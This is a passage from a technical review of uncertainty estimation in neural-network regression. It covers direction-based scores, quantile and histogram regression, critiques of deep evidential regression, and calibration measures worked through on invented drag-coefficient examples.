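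The averaging argument applies to inputs with conflicting targets in the training data, so it explains aleatoric uncertainty. It does not imply that d̂ will shorten on an unfamiliar input, because the training data contain no targets for that input to average. For example, a cat-or-dog classifier can still output (1, 0) for a bird, which gives a score of zero.

### Single numbers and the problem of the sign

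A single number y entered as the vector (y, y) has length √2·|y|. Its direction is (0.707, 0.707) for every positive y and (−0.707, −0.707) for every negative y, so the direction encodes only the sign of y.

Every drag coefficient is positive, so all cars have the same direction, and wind-tunnel readings of 0.30 and 0.32 differ only in magnitude. The network can minimise its direction loss by always outputting (0.707, 0.707), and the score is then zero for every input, including the three-wheeler. All of the error is in R̂, where the lower bound gives no information. Subtracting the average drag from the targets would not solve this, because although readings for an average car would then scatter on both sides of zero, those for an unusually streamlined car would all be negative.

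The proposition about noise does not cover this case because it assumes independent noise in each coordinate, while duplication adds the same noise to both. The noise lies along the line through (1, 1) and has no perpendicular component to change the direction. If the noise never changes the sign of y, the proof's leading term is zero instead of σ². This follows from the proof's assumptions and is not a published finding.

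Noise does affect the score when it changes the sign. The table gives σ̂ for a target with mean 8 and Gaussian noise, calculated for a network that minimises the squared loss exactly with λ = 0.

| True noise (standard deviation) | Readings with the wrong sign | σ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.003% | 0.01 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.8 |
| 8 | 16% | 5.0 |
| 20 | 34% | 20.1 |

The estimate is nearly exact when the noise is much larger than the signal, and almost zero when the noise is a quarter of the signal. This is the opposite of the proposition, in which the estimate is most accurate when the noise is small. Large noise also distorts the prediction. In the last row, the network would predict 9.7 instead of 8, because the product of an average magnitude and an average direction is not the average of their products.

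The main toy experiment falls mostly in the favourable range. Choi and colleagues trained HCM on y = x³ for x between −4 and 4 and added noise only between −2 and 2, with a standard deviation that rose from 0 at x = −2 to 20 at x = 2. In this interval x³ stays within 8 of zero, so the sign flips often except near the left end. They report that σ̂ closely followed the true noise, as expected from the table. The same experiment on x³ + 100 would have almost no sign changes, and an ideally trained network would report almost no noise.

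Another test of HCM used targets with two valid answers, y = √x and y = −√x. The score grew as the two branches moved apart. Their directions are opposite and average to zero, so u = R̂, the largest score possible for a d̂ no longer than one. Branches at 10 + √x and 10 − √x would both be positive for any x below 100, so they would have the same direction and the score at the minimum of the loss would be zero. HCM's score also rose with Gaussian and Laplace noise in two other tests. At the minimum of the loss, noise can raise the score only where it changes the target's sign.

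HCM's uncertainty bands widened beyond the cubic's training range. A slight drift in d̂ may be enough to cause this, because R̂ is large there. At x = 4, the correct R̂ is about 90, so a d̂ that is 1% too short gives a σ̂ of about 13.

A real network does not reach the exact minimum of its loss, and its deviations from that minimum can indicate uncertainty. For example, Choi and colleagues found that HCM's score correlated with the error on depth images with added noise, even though depths in a room are always positive. For positive targets, the score's usefulness therefore depends on how d̂ happens to deviate from its optimum, which the theory does not describe. The direction of (y, y) is the same for every positive y. Replacing it with (y, 1) would at least make the direction change with y, so that noise could shorten the average.

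### Quantiles from one output

The τ-quantile of a quantity is the value that it falls below with probability τ. For example, if 90% of a car's drag readings are below 0.32, then 0.32 is the 0.9-quantile. *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* (Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz, 2018) proposed simultaneous quantile regression, in which one network learns all the quantiles. The network takes τ as an extra input, so it computes f(x, τ) and keeps its single output.

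Training uses the pinball loss, which for a prediction ŷ is

τ(y − ŷ) if y ≥ ŷ, and (1 − τ)(ŷ − y) otherwise

At τ = 0.9, a prediction 0.01 too low has a loss of 0.009, and one 0.01 too high has a loss of 0.001. Because the loss is nine times as large for an underestimate as for an overestimate of the same size, training raises the prediction until only one reading in ten lies above it. In general, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to ŷ is F(ŷ) − τ, where F(ŷ) is the probability that y is at most ŷ. The derivative is zero when ŷ is the τ-quantile. At τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error and the prediction is the median.

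During training, the network gets a new random τ between 0 and 1 for each example at each step, so the same weights learn every quantile. At test time, the 95% interval runs from f(x, 0.025) to f(x, 0.975), and its width is the uncertainty. If these outputs are 0.30 and 0.33 and the median is 0.31, the interval extends further above the median than below it, an asymmetry that a Gaussian variance head cannot represent. Computing the median and the interval takes three independent passes, which can run in parallel.

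Like ZigZag, this design adds an input slot but no output, so strictly speaking it has no extra head. Unlike ZigZag's, its loss fits the width of the interval to the scatter of the data, and in that respect the design resembles a variance head. On standard tabular datasets, Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz obtained intervals whose coverage was close to the intended level.

It also has a weakness similar to variance overfitting. A large network can return yᵢ for training example i at every τ. The pinball loss is then zero and all the quantiles coincide, so the interval has no width. On new data, the intervals are likely to be too narrow. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (2020) reports that three standard regularisers (two penalties on weight size, and dropout) did not adequately resolve the loss's problems, although regularisation is known to help when a network learns only one quantile.

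The predicted quantiles can also cross. For example, the network may return a 0.8-quantile above its 0.9-quantile, which is impossible for a real distribution. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz found that learning all the levels jointly greatly reduced crossing, but the loss does not rule it out.

*QUTCC* (2025) reconstructs images from indirect measurements, using a U-Net that takes a quantile level as input and predicts that quantile for each pixel. It adds conformal calibration, which uses held-out data to adjust the intervals to a chosen coverage. This addresses intervals that are too narrow, but only on familiar data.

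Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz present the interval as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty only. For epistemic uncertainty, they train separate functions called orthonormal certificates. Each certificate is a weighted sum of the features in the network's last hidden layer, trained to equal zero on every training example. A constraint keeps the certificates different from one another and stops them from being zero everywhere. If two features are always equal for ordinary cars, their difference is a useful certificate, because it is non-zero for a three-wheeler that breaks the pattern. The certificates can be added to a trained network, but they amount to an uncertainty head because they are extra outputs used only for uncertainty.

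### Regression over bins

A network can also predict a number by dividing its range into bins and giving each bin a probability. *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses* (Imani and White, 2018) uses a network with one output per bin and a softmax that makes the outputs positive and sum to one. The prediction is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities. If the network assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to drag values of 0.29, 0.31 and 0.33, the prediction is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.013. Probabilities of 0.5 each for 0.25 and 0.37 would give the same prediction, but with a standard deviation of 0.06 and two separate peaks.

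Training first turns each target into a histogram. The version that Imani and White recommend places a narrow Gaussian of fixed width around y and calculates the share cᵢ that falls in each bin. The histogram loss is then

−Σ cᵢ log hᵢ(x)

where hᵢ(x) is the network's probability for bin i. This is the usual cross-entropy loss for classification, with a smoothed label in place of a one-hot label.

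Imani and White state that their goal was to predict the mean more accurately, not to offer another method for learning distributions. They attribute the improvement in accuracy to the gradients. The gradient for each bin, before the softmax, is proportional to hᵢ − cᵢ, which is always between −1 and 1, whereas the gradient of the squared error is unbounded. *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* (Imani, Luedemann and colleagues, 2024) tests several other explanations, including that predicting a whole distribution forces the network to learn better features. It concludes that the benefit comes from easier optimisation, not from the extra information.

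Bins introduce a small bias because the network can assign probability only to whole bins. Imani and colleagues prove that with Gaussian smoothing, the bias in the mean is at most half a bin width, provided the smoothed targets have almost no probability outside the range of the bins. With bins 0.02 wide, this bias could shift the predicted drag by up to 0.01. A suitable smoothing width can make the bias small even with few bins.

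Using the histogram as an uncertainty estimate requires another correction. The network learns the average of the smoothed targets, so the variance of its histogram is roughly the noise variance plus the smoothing variance. If the readings scatter by 0.01 and the smoothing has a width of 0.02, the histogram's standard deviation is about 0.022. A perfectly repeatable measurement would still appear to have an uncertainty of 0.02. The smoothing width is known, so a user can subtract its square from the histogram's variance.

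The range of the bins also limits what the network can express. With bins from 0.2 to 0.5, the network cannot predict a drag of 0.8 for a three-wheeler, and its standard deviation cannot exceed 0.15. Within the range, a histogram can represent noise of almost any shape. The outputs together make up the prediction, so regression over bins has no extra head in the loose sense. As with quantiles, the loss fits the spread to the data, so the spread measures aleatoric uncertainty.

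### Noise inside the network

Gaussian neural networks place the uncertainty in the hidden layers instead of the output. Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß (2026), in *Gaussian Neural Networks*, treat each hidden unit's activity a as a noisy signal with a learned mean μ and variance σ². An additional loss, summed over the hidden units, has the form of the Gaussian loss for a variance head:

½[(μ − a)²/σ² + log σ²]

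The loss penalises activities far from their expected values and needs no labels. In the sparse version, a unit's variance depends only on that unit's activity, which adds three parameters per unit. In the dense version, the variance depends on the whole previous layer. A variance close to zero would make the loss unbounded, so the variance has a minimum, set to 0.5 in the experiments.

The extra loss is mainly meant to regularise the network by discouraging it from learning overcomplicated functions. The sparse version was more accurate than a standard network on nine of ten datasets and tied on the tenth. For ordinary predictions, a user can discard the learned means and variances after training.

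To estimate uncertainty, the user keeps the variances, adds random noise of the learned size to the hidden activities, runs the network repeatedly and measures the spread of the predictions. This procedure resembles Monte Carlo dropout and requires repeated sampling, unlike designs that read the score directly from the prediction. A setting γ multiplies the noise, which changes the size of the reported uncertainty. Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß note that there is no reason to expect good calibration by default, and they did not fit γ to data.

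They compared the predicted distributions with those of a variance head using the Gaussian loss on test data, where lower is better. The sparse network did better on four of five regression datasets, scoring 1.99 against 3.02 on yacht data, for example. It did worse at predicting age from photographs, scoring 7.57 against 4.50. For classification, they tested whether wrong predictions got higher uncertainty than correct ones. On images of clothing, this was true in 83% of comparisons for the sparse network and 90% for the standard one. The two networks were close on three of the other four datasets.

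Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß also dispute the common view that a variance head measures only aleatoric uncertainty. The head learns the size of the error, which includes the model's mistakes as well as noise. They expect their hidden variances to rise on unusual inputs for a similar reason. The argument works for parts of the training data that the model fits badly. It is weaker for inputs outside the training data, because errors there never enter the loss. They did not test such inputs in their experiments.

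### What the outputs may do on unfamiliar inputs

None of these losses directly controls the score on an out-of-distribution input, but networks may still behave usefully there. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often approach a constant as inputs move further from the training data. This constant is often close to the best single answer the network could give without seeing the input, which for squared error is the average of the training targets.

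This tendency would affect the designs differently. Suppose 95% of the training cars have drag coefficients between 0.24 and 0.40. A quantile network that ignored the input would give roughly that range as its interval for the three-wheeler, a width of 0.16, compared with perhaps 0.03 for a familiar saloon. A network with bins would return the histogram of all the training cars, which is similarly wide. Both outputs would therefore indicate epistemic uncertainty, although the losses train the networks only to represent the scatter of the data.

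For HCM, the result depends on whether the training directions differ. In a classifier with ten equally common classes, the average direction has 0.1 in every position and a length of 0.316. An output equal to that average would score 0.684, compared with almost zero for a familiar image. Drag coefficients are all positive, so entering them as (y, y) gives every car the same unit vector. The average is also that vector, so the score would stay at zero. The cubic in the toy experiment has as many negative as positive targets, so its average direction has a length near zero. If the network's outputs moved towards that average outside the training range, the score would rise there.

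Even where the tendency helps, the score cannot distinguish an unfamiliar input from noisy data. A familiar input with readings scattered between 0.24 and 0.40 would get the same interval as the three-wheeler. An unfamiliar input, such as the bird, may also resemble the training data enough to get a confident answer.

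## What theory shows such a network can and cannot know

Each design described so far adds something to ordinary regression, such as an input slot, an anchor, a quantile level or a set of bins. A short calculation shows why the addition is necessary, and further results show limits on what any addition can achieve.

### What squared error leaves out

Suppose the drag readings for one car have mean m and variance v. If the network predicts f, the expected squared error is

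E[(y − f)²] = (f − m)² + v

Only the first term depends on f, so training moves f towards m regardless of v. If one car reads 0.31 every time and another reads 0.25 and 0.37 equally often, the lowest achievable loss is 0 for the first and 0.0036 for the second, but the expected gradient is 2(f − 0.31) for both. A network that minimises the loss therefore returns 0.31 for both. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) also point out in *Deep Evidential Regression* that squared error encourages a model to learn the average correct answer without modelling the noise around it.

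More data or a larger network would not change this. Information about the variance has to come from another loss, another target or the way the network departs from the minimum of its loss. For example, a second output trained to predict y² would give the variance as E[y²] − m², but it would effectively be an uncertainty head.

Classifiers are an exception because the mean of the target determines its noise. If the target is 1 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", its mean is the probability p of a dog, and its variance is p(1 − p). A classifier trained by squared error therefore learns its aleatoric uncertainty without an extra output.

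### Why single outcomes do not reveal a model's ignorance

The probability p may be wrong, and p alone does not show how wrong. Some methods therefore predict a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over possible values of p. For the fair coin in the pair-prediction example, this distribution puts all its weight on a heads probability of 0.5. For the coin of an unknown kind, it puts half its weight on 0.9 and half on 0.1. Both distributions give heads a 50% chance, but only the second represents ignorance of the coin's bias.

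A loss is proper if an honest forecast has the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Squared error and log loss are strictly proper for ordinary probabilities, which is why a classifier can learn probabilities from labels that are only 0 or 1. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) concluded in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that no loss seems to be strictly proper for second-order distributions, which are distributions over those probabilities.

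The core of the problem fits in one line. Let Q be what the forecaster believes, R what the forecaster reports, and L(R, y) the loss when the outcome is y. For a coin toss, the expected loss is

q · L(R, heads) + (1 − q) · L(R, tails)

where q is the average heads probability under Q. Nothing else about Q appears. Since q is 0.5 for both coins, whichever report is best for one is also best for the other, and no loss can single out the honest report in both cases.

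The same holds for measured numbers. Suppose an engineer is sure that a car's true drag is 0.31 and that the tunnel's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. A colleague also estimates the drag at 0.31, but with a standard deviation of 0.04, and thinks the noise is only 0.03. If the distributions are Gaussian, both expect the same spread of readings, because 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.05², so one reading per car gives no evidence for either view over the other.

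Bengs and colleagues prove their theorems for two broad classes of loss. One class rewards only the accuracy of the average forecast, and the other favours spread-out reports over certain ones. As worded in the January 2023 version, the theorems rule out even proper losses, not just strictly proper ones, which seems too strong. The squared error of the average forecast belongs to the first class and is proper, because an honest report ties for best with every other report that has the same average. This counterexample comes from a direct calculation, not a published correction. Such a loss still does not reward a correct report of ignorance, so the conclusion about strictly proper losses stands.

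Bengs and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch in the loss, which compares a distribution over probabilities with a single outcome. A fair comparison would need samples of the true probability, which cannot exist because each input has only one true probability. They infer that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian, meaning that it must start from a prior belief, which then influences the estimate. Pair prediction avoids this result by using two answers per input, because the chance of two heads in a row does differ between the coins.

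### Deep evidential regression and its critics

The best-known attempt to learn a second-order distribution for regression is the method of Amini and colleagues. Its network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a belief about the mean μ and variance σ² of the target:

σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β), and μ ~ Gaussian(γ, σ²/ν)

The prediction is γ. The aleatoric variance is the expected value of σ², β/(α − 1). The epistemic variance is the variance of μ, β/(ν(α − 1)). The parameter ν acts as a count of imaginary past measurements, so a higher ν means more evidence for the mean. The method has an uncertainty head, but it is relevant here because it is meant to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in one pass.

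Averaging over all values of μ and σ² gives a Student-t distribution for the target, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of that distribution plus a penalty on evidence for wrong answers:

λ · |y − γ| · (2ν + α)

Amini and colleagues tested the method by training a network to predict depth from single photographs, using more than 27,000 images, all of indoor scenes. They report a calibration error of 0.033, compared with 0.048 for an ensemble and 0.126 for Monte Carlo dropout. On outdoor driving scenes, the network's uncertainty rose about as clearly as with the other two methods.

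Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, showed that the loss cannot determine all four outputs. The Student-t distribution depends on β and ν only through the combination β(1 + ν)/ν, so the two can rise or fall together without changing the fit. In this example, γ is 0.31 and α is 3 in both rows:

| ν | β | Aleatoric standard deviation | Epistemic standard deviation |
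|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0002 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 0.25 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

The two rows give every reading the same likelihood but attribute the uncertainty to opposite causes. Only the penalty distinguishes them, and it favours the smaller ν whatever the data. If ν goes to zero along this path while α stays fixed, the aleatoric variance also goes to zero and the method reports all the noise as epistemic uncertainty.

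Bengs and colleagues analyze the same loss by considering a network that has learned the mean exactly. Such a network should report an infinite ν, but the penalty is then infinite for any reading that differs even slightly from γ. Reporting less certainty gives a lower loss, so the accurate report does not minimize it.

To find out why the method worked in practice, Meinert and colleagues repeated the original toy experiment, training 50 networks on 1,000 noisy points from a cubic curve between −4 and 4. Early in training, the penalty pushed ν down fastest where the errors were largest, and those first errors largely set its final value. The reported epistemic uncertainty therefore measured how slowly the network had fitted each region. On a cubic, the largest early errors lie at the ends of the range, which probably helps this uncertainty rise beyond them. The aleatoric estimate was far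 too low, peaking at about 0.7 when the true noise was 3 everywhere. The width of the Student-t distribution, √(β(1 + ν)/(αν)), matched the noise well.

They then reran the depth task. The original epistemic score was almost the same as the Student-t width, a quantity normally associated with noise, and their own replacement, 1/√ν, was less useful. They also trained an ordinary variance head on the task. Between 26,000 and 45,000 steps of a single training run, its calibration got worse while it got better at separating indoor from outdoor images, so the best version of the network for calibration was not the best for rejection.

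Meinert and colleagues still see a use for the method when a high score only sends the decision to a person. The score's exact value then matters little, and a heuristic that needs no out-of-distribution examples in training is valuable. They advise users to validate it carefully.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, later found similar problems for classification and counts, and described the resulting epistemic scores as relative, not absolute. Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, stressed that the learned epistemic uncertainty does not vanish even with infinite data, although by definition it should. They interpreted the methods as OOD detectors that can succeed in practice despite poor uncertainty estimates.

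The replies have been mostly practical. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) adds a term to the loss because the gradient shrinks to zero where the network reports high uncertainty, which stops the network from learning from those examples. This fixes a training problem but not the ambiguity between β and ν, which comes from the likelihood itself. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to clicks on ranked results, acknowledges that the loss does not give the right shape of distribution. It keeps the approach as a heuristic, with early stopping and a term that rewards spread. Some applied work is less cautious. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), on predicting the responses of single cells, calls evidential learning a promising solution to overconfidence.

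Part of the dispute is about what epistemic uncertainty is for. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared methods on CIFAR-10H by how well their scores detected out-of-distribution inputs, selected useful new training examples, and estimated regret. Regret is the part of the error on a given input that a better model could remove. The methods' ranking on regret was largely different from their rankings on the other two tasks. A heuristic such as evidential regression can therefore be good at rejecting anomalies but poor at estimating how wrong a prediction is.

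### When a network can forecast its own loss

A more modest aim is to forecast the loss on each input, whatever its cause. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) study this for yes-or-no predictions in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* A forecast p already implies an expected loss, which is the average loss the network would have if the forecast were correct. With squared error, this is p(1 − p). They ask when a separate model trained to predict the loss can do better.

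If the true probability is p*, the actual expected loss is

p(1 − p) + (p* − p)(1 − 2p)

The second term is the gap between the implied loss and the actual loss. A loss predictor can improve on p(1 − p) only by finding inputs where this term is consistently positive or negative, and on those inputs the forecast p must also be consistently too high or too low.

Suppose a network predicts whether each vehicle in a fleet will exceed a drag limit. The fleet has equal numbers of saloons and vans, and the network gives every vehicle a probability of 0.2, but 10% of the saloons and 30% of the vans actually exceed the limit.

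| Body | Forecast | True probability | Implied loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saloon | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Van | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The network is perfectly calibrated over the whole fleet, since 20% of the cars exceed the limit, and its implied loss is correct on average. But it fails a stricter test called multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group that a chosen class of functions can pick out. A loss predictor that sees the body type can forecast losses of 0.10 and 0.22. Its success also shows that the network can be repaired by changing its forecasts to 0.1 and 0.3. The implied losses then become 0.09 and 0.21, which are correct, so the loss predictor can no longer improve on them.

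Gollakota and colleagues prove that this link is general. They define a loss predictor's advantage as how much it lowers the mean squared error of the loss forecasts. In the example, the advantage is 0.0036. The multicalibration error is at least half the best advantage in a class of loss predictors, and at most the square root of the best advantage in a slightly larger class. Finding a useful loss predictor is therefore about as hard as finding a group on which the network is miscalibrated.

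This is an argument against adding an uncertainty head to a classifier. If a head trained to predict the loss does so clearly better than p(1 − p), the main output has an error that further training could remove. The head may still help during training by exposing such errors. It can also help with tasks where a prediction may not imply any loss of its own, such as image segmentation or predicting a drag coefficient. A predicted coefficient of 0.31, for example, does not imply any particular error.

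The theorem cannot detect miscalibration at p = 0.5, where the factor (1 − 2p) is zero. A network that always outputs 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 whatever the outcome, so it predicts its own loss perfectly even though its predictions are useless and may be far from calibrated. The result also depends on what information is available. A hospital that has patients' histories may predict the errors of an X-ray model that was given only the images, however well the model used them.

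In experiments on two tabular datasets, credit defaults and bank marketing, Gollakota and colleagues trained four kinds of loss predictor on six kinds of base model. The loss predictors' advantage over the base model's own estimate of its loss grew with that model's worst calibration error across 13 to 15 subgroups, and was negligible for well-calibrated models, including standard neural networks. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) extends the theorem to right-or-wrong errors and relates the quality of a model's error ranking to how well it can predict its own mistakes.

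### Far from the training data

All these results are averages over the distribution that supplied the data. Two networks that agree on every training car have the same training loss, whatever answers they give for a three-wheeler outside the training data. Those answers depend on the architecture and the training procedure, so they have to be determined by experiment.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* reports the most general regularity found so far, which is that a network's outputs tend to drift towards a constant as its inputs become less familiar. The study covered eight datasets of images and text, several architectures and three losses: cross-entropy, squared error and the Gaussian loss of a variance head. The researchers measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a small classifier to tell it from the training data. The more easily the classifier separated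 the two sets, the closer the main network's outputs generally came to the best constant answer.

Training shapes the weights of the later layers to respond to a few directions in the features of familiar inputs. The features of an unfamiliar input fall partly outside those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the fixed bias terms dominate the output. In the trained networks examined, the biases alone produced an output close to the best single answer to give regardless of input. A proof supports part of this explanation for a simplified kind of network.

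Designers cannot rely on this pattern as a guarantee. It has exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to cause an error. The work concerns inputs with many dimensions, such as images, and the researchers do not claim to know when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

For a network with a single output, the drift doesn't help detect anomalies and may hide them. If the average training car has a drag of 0.31, the prediction for the three-wheeler moves towards 0.31 and looks ordinary. The drift could also weaken scores based on disagreement. The best constant depends on the data and the loss, not on the anchor or the random starting weights, so a complete drift would make the predictions of Δ-UQ, or of a deep ensemble, agree. In ZigZag, the second pass would return either the same average or a copy of the first answer, so the score would be zero in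 both cases. These are inferences from the reported tendency, and a partial drift could leave plenty of disagreement.

The drift helps when the constant is a cautious answer. The same study used squared error to train networks to predict the reward of each possible action on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Naming the right class scored 1, naming a wrong one scored −4, and abstaining scored 0. Without seeing the image, the average reward for naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best constant prediction favours abstaining. As the researchers added more noise to the images, these networks abstained more often. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining is never the correct label. The two kinds of network earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictors' advantage grew as the images became less familiar.

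### Training on artificial unfamiliar inputs

A designer can also train the network to be uncertain outside the data instead of relying on the drift. *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (Hafner, Tran and colleagues, 2018) does this by adding random noise to the training inputs. One part of the loss fits the real examples as usual. The other penalises the network if its output at the noisy inputs differs from a wide distribution, which the paper centres on the original example's answer. The designer chooses the size of the input noise, the width of the distribution and the weight of the penalty.

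One experiment used a noisy sine curve with data in only two bands. Each network began with 10 labelled points and repeatedly chose where to get the next label. A network with an ordinary variance head was overconfident outside the bands and soon overfitted. The networks trained with noisy inputs stayed uncertain there, chose more informative points and reached lower errors.

The method assumes that uncertainty learned just outside the training data will extend to all inputs farther away. Hafner and colleagues state this as a hypothesis, supported by earlier work and their own experiments. The hypothesis is most plausible with one input, where any distant point lies past one end of the training data or the other, but a car body has many thousands of coordinates. Small random changes to a saloon's coordinates produce a slightly dented saloon, and no realistic amount of noise turns it into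 a three-wheeler.

The size of the noise is also a compromise. If it is too small, the altered inputs still describe ordinary cars, and the network learns to report high uncertainty for familiar shapes. If it is too large, the network may learn to report high uncertainty for obvious nonsense but low uncertainty for a plausible new design. The method also needs an output that can express a wide distribution, such as quantiles or bins, rather than a single drag coefficient.

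## Calibration: how it is measured and what the tests found

Researchers use several measures to compare a network's stated uncertainty with its errors on held-out examples, and a small example shows how they differ.

### Six cars, measured for calibration

Suppose a network predicts the drag coefficients of six cars and gives a standard deviation σ for each prediction, and wind tunnel tests then measure the true values. The figures are invented and are in thousandths.

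| Car | Stated σ | Size of error | Error ÷ σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 1.67 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| D | 5 | 9 | 1.80 |
| E | 6 | 14 | 2.33 |
| F | 8 | 20 | 2.50 |

Coverage at k standard deviations is the share of cars for which

|y − ŷ| ≤ kσ

If the errors are Gaussian and every σ is right, coverage should be about 68% at one standard deviation, 95% at two and 99.7% at three. Here it is 33%, 67% and 100%, so the network is overconfident.

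Coverage at three widths leaves all the other widths untested. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) compare stated and observed coverage at many levels, and the miscalibration area turns that comparison into one number. If F(p) is the share of true values inside the intervals with stated level p, the area is

∫ |F(p) − p| dp, with p running from 0 to 1

The area is 0 for perfect calibration and at most 0.5. For a Gaussian, an error of 0.5σ lies on the edge of the 38% interval, so car A is covered at every level from 38% up. The other five cars are covered starting at 55%, 90%, 93%, 98% and 99%. Far too few cars are covered at the middle levels, so the area is 0.29.

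Both measures pool all the cars, so a network could pass by being too cautious about some and too confident about others. The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) of Levi and colleagues (2019) partly guards against this. It sorts the predictions by σ, divides them into B bins and compares stated and actual error in each:

ENCE = (1/B) Σ |RMSE_b − RMV_b| / RMV_b

RMSE_b is the root mean squared error in bin b, and RMV_b is the square root of the average stated variance in that bin. With two bins, the stated error for cars A to C is 3.1 and the actual error is 3.4, a relative gap of 0.10. For cars D to F, the stated error is 6.5 and the actual error is 15.0, a relative gap of 1.33. The ENCE is the average of the two gaps, 0.71, and nearly all of it comes from cars D to F, which have the largest σ.

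Sharpness is the typical size of the reported uncertainty, here an average σ of 4.7. Of two calibrated networks, the sharper one is better, but a small σ is not an advantage in an overconfident network.

### Ranking, and what a change of scale does

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the uncertainties with the order of the errors. If d is the difference between a car's two ranks and n is the number of cars, then without ties

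ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Only cars B and C are out of order, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.94. Pearson's correlation is 0.96 here. It uses the values instead of the ranks, so it also depends on how close the relation is to a straight line.

The relative area under the lift curve (rAULC) measures how much the average error falls when a user keeps only the most certain predictions. Definitions vary in detail, and for classifiers accuracy takes the place of error. In a version for regression, E_k is the mean error of the k cars with the smallest σ, and the lift is

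1 − E_k/E_n

For k = 1 to 6, the mean errors are 1, 3, 3, 4.5, 6.4 and 8.7, and the average lift is 0.489. A perfect ordering would give an average lift of 0.508, so the rAULC, which is the ratio of the two, is 0.96. The rAULC is about 0 for a random ordering and 1 for a perfect one.

Now double every σ and compute everything again.

| Measure | Original σ | Doubled σ |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage at 1, 2 and 3σ | 33%, 67%, 100% | 67%, 100%, 100% |
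| Miscalibration area | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| ENCE | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness (average σ) | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| rAULC | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Multiplying by a thousand would leave the last three rows unchanged too. rAULC measures ranking, although papers often report it as a calibration measure. ZigZag's rAULC scores, for example, don't show whether its error bars are the right width.

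Doubling also leaves an ENCE of 0.31 because the two bins need different factors. The stated error for cars A to C is now 6.2, but the actual error is 3.4, while the predictions for cars D to F are still slightly overconfident.

A low correlation does not prove that the uncertainties are wrong, because individual errors are partly luck. If every σ is exactly right and the errors are Gaussian, a car with twice the σ of another will have the larger error in only about 70% of comparisons, or (2/π) arctan 2. If every car has the same σ, the correlation will be near zero however well calibrated the network is. Correlations are most useful for comparing methods on the same data, though the methods' own errors may still differ.

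### From a raw score to an error bar

ZigZag's distance between two drag predictions is nominally in units of drag, but its scale depends on how much the network copies its second argument. HCM's score u grows with the square of the noise when the noise is small. Both scores must be converted using held-out data before they can serve as error bars.

The simplest conversion multiplies every score by one factor T. If the user wants the highest Gaussian likelihood on the held-out data, the best factor satisfies

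T² = average of (y − ŷ)²/u²

For the six cars, T is 1.76. A user who cares most about coverage at one standard deviation would choose a T closer to 2, because at 1.76 car D falls just outside its interval and only half the cars are covered. The two criteria would give the same T on a large sample if the errors divided by u followed a Gaussian. Using a single factor also assumes that the error is proportional to the score, which HCM's theory contradicts for u.

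Isotonic regression drops that assumption. It finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases, so a higher score never maps to a smaller expected error. In order of σ, the six errors are 1, 5, 3, 9, 14 and 20. The 5 and the 3 are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, and the fitted values are 1, 4, 4, 9, 14 and 20. With only six cars, the curve does little more than reproduce the errors, so a real application needs many more. There is also no data above the largest held-out score. If the curve stays flat there, as is common, a three-wheeler with a σ of 60 gets the same expected error as car F.

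Kuleshov and colleagues apply isotonic regression to the interval levels instead. The network's stated 95% intervals contain about 67% of the cars, so a user who wants a 67% interval takes the one labelled 95%. The correction is the same for every input, whatever its score.

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee. In a common version, the user computes the ratio |y − ŷ|/u for each of n held-out examples and sorts the ratios. For coverage of 1 − α, the user takes the k-th smallest ratio, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, and calls it q. The interval for a new input is

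ŷ ± q·u

If the new example comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its ratio is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 ratios. The chance that it is among the k smallest is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This holds regardless of the shape of the errors or the quality of the network. With six held-out cars, the highest level that can be guaranteed is 6/7, or 86%, with intervals of ±2.5σ. A 95% interval needs at least 19 cars.

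Choi and colleagues note that this coverage typically holds only on average, not for each input. Suppose 90% of a fleet are saloons, with 99% coverage, and 10% are vans, with 59% coverage. The average coverage is exactly 95%, which meets a 95% guarantee, but the interval misses the true value for 41% of the vans.

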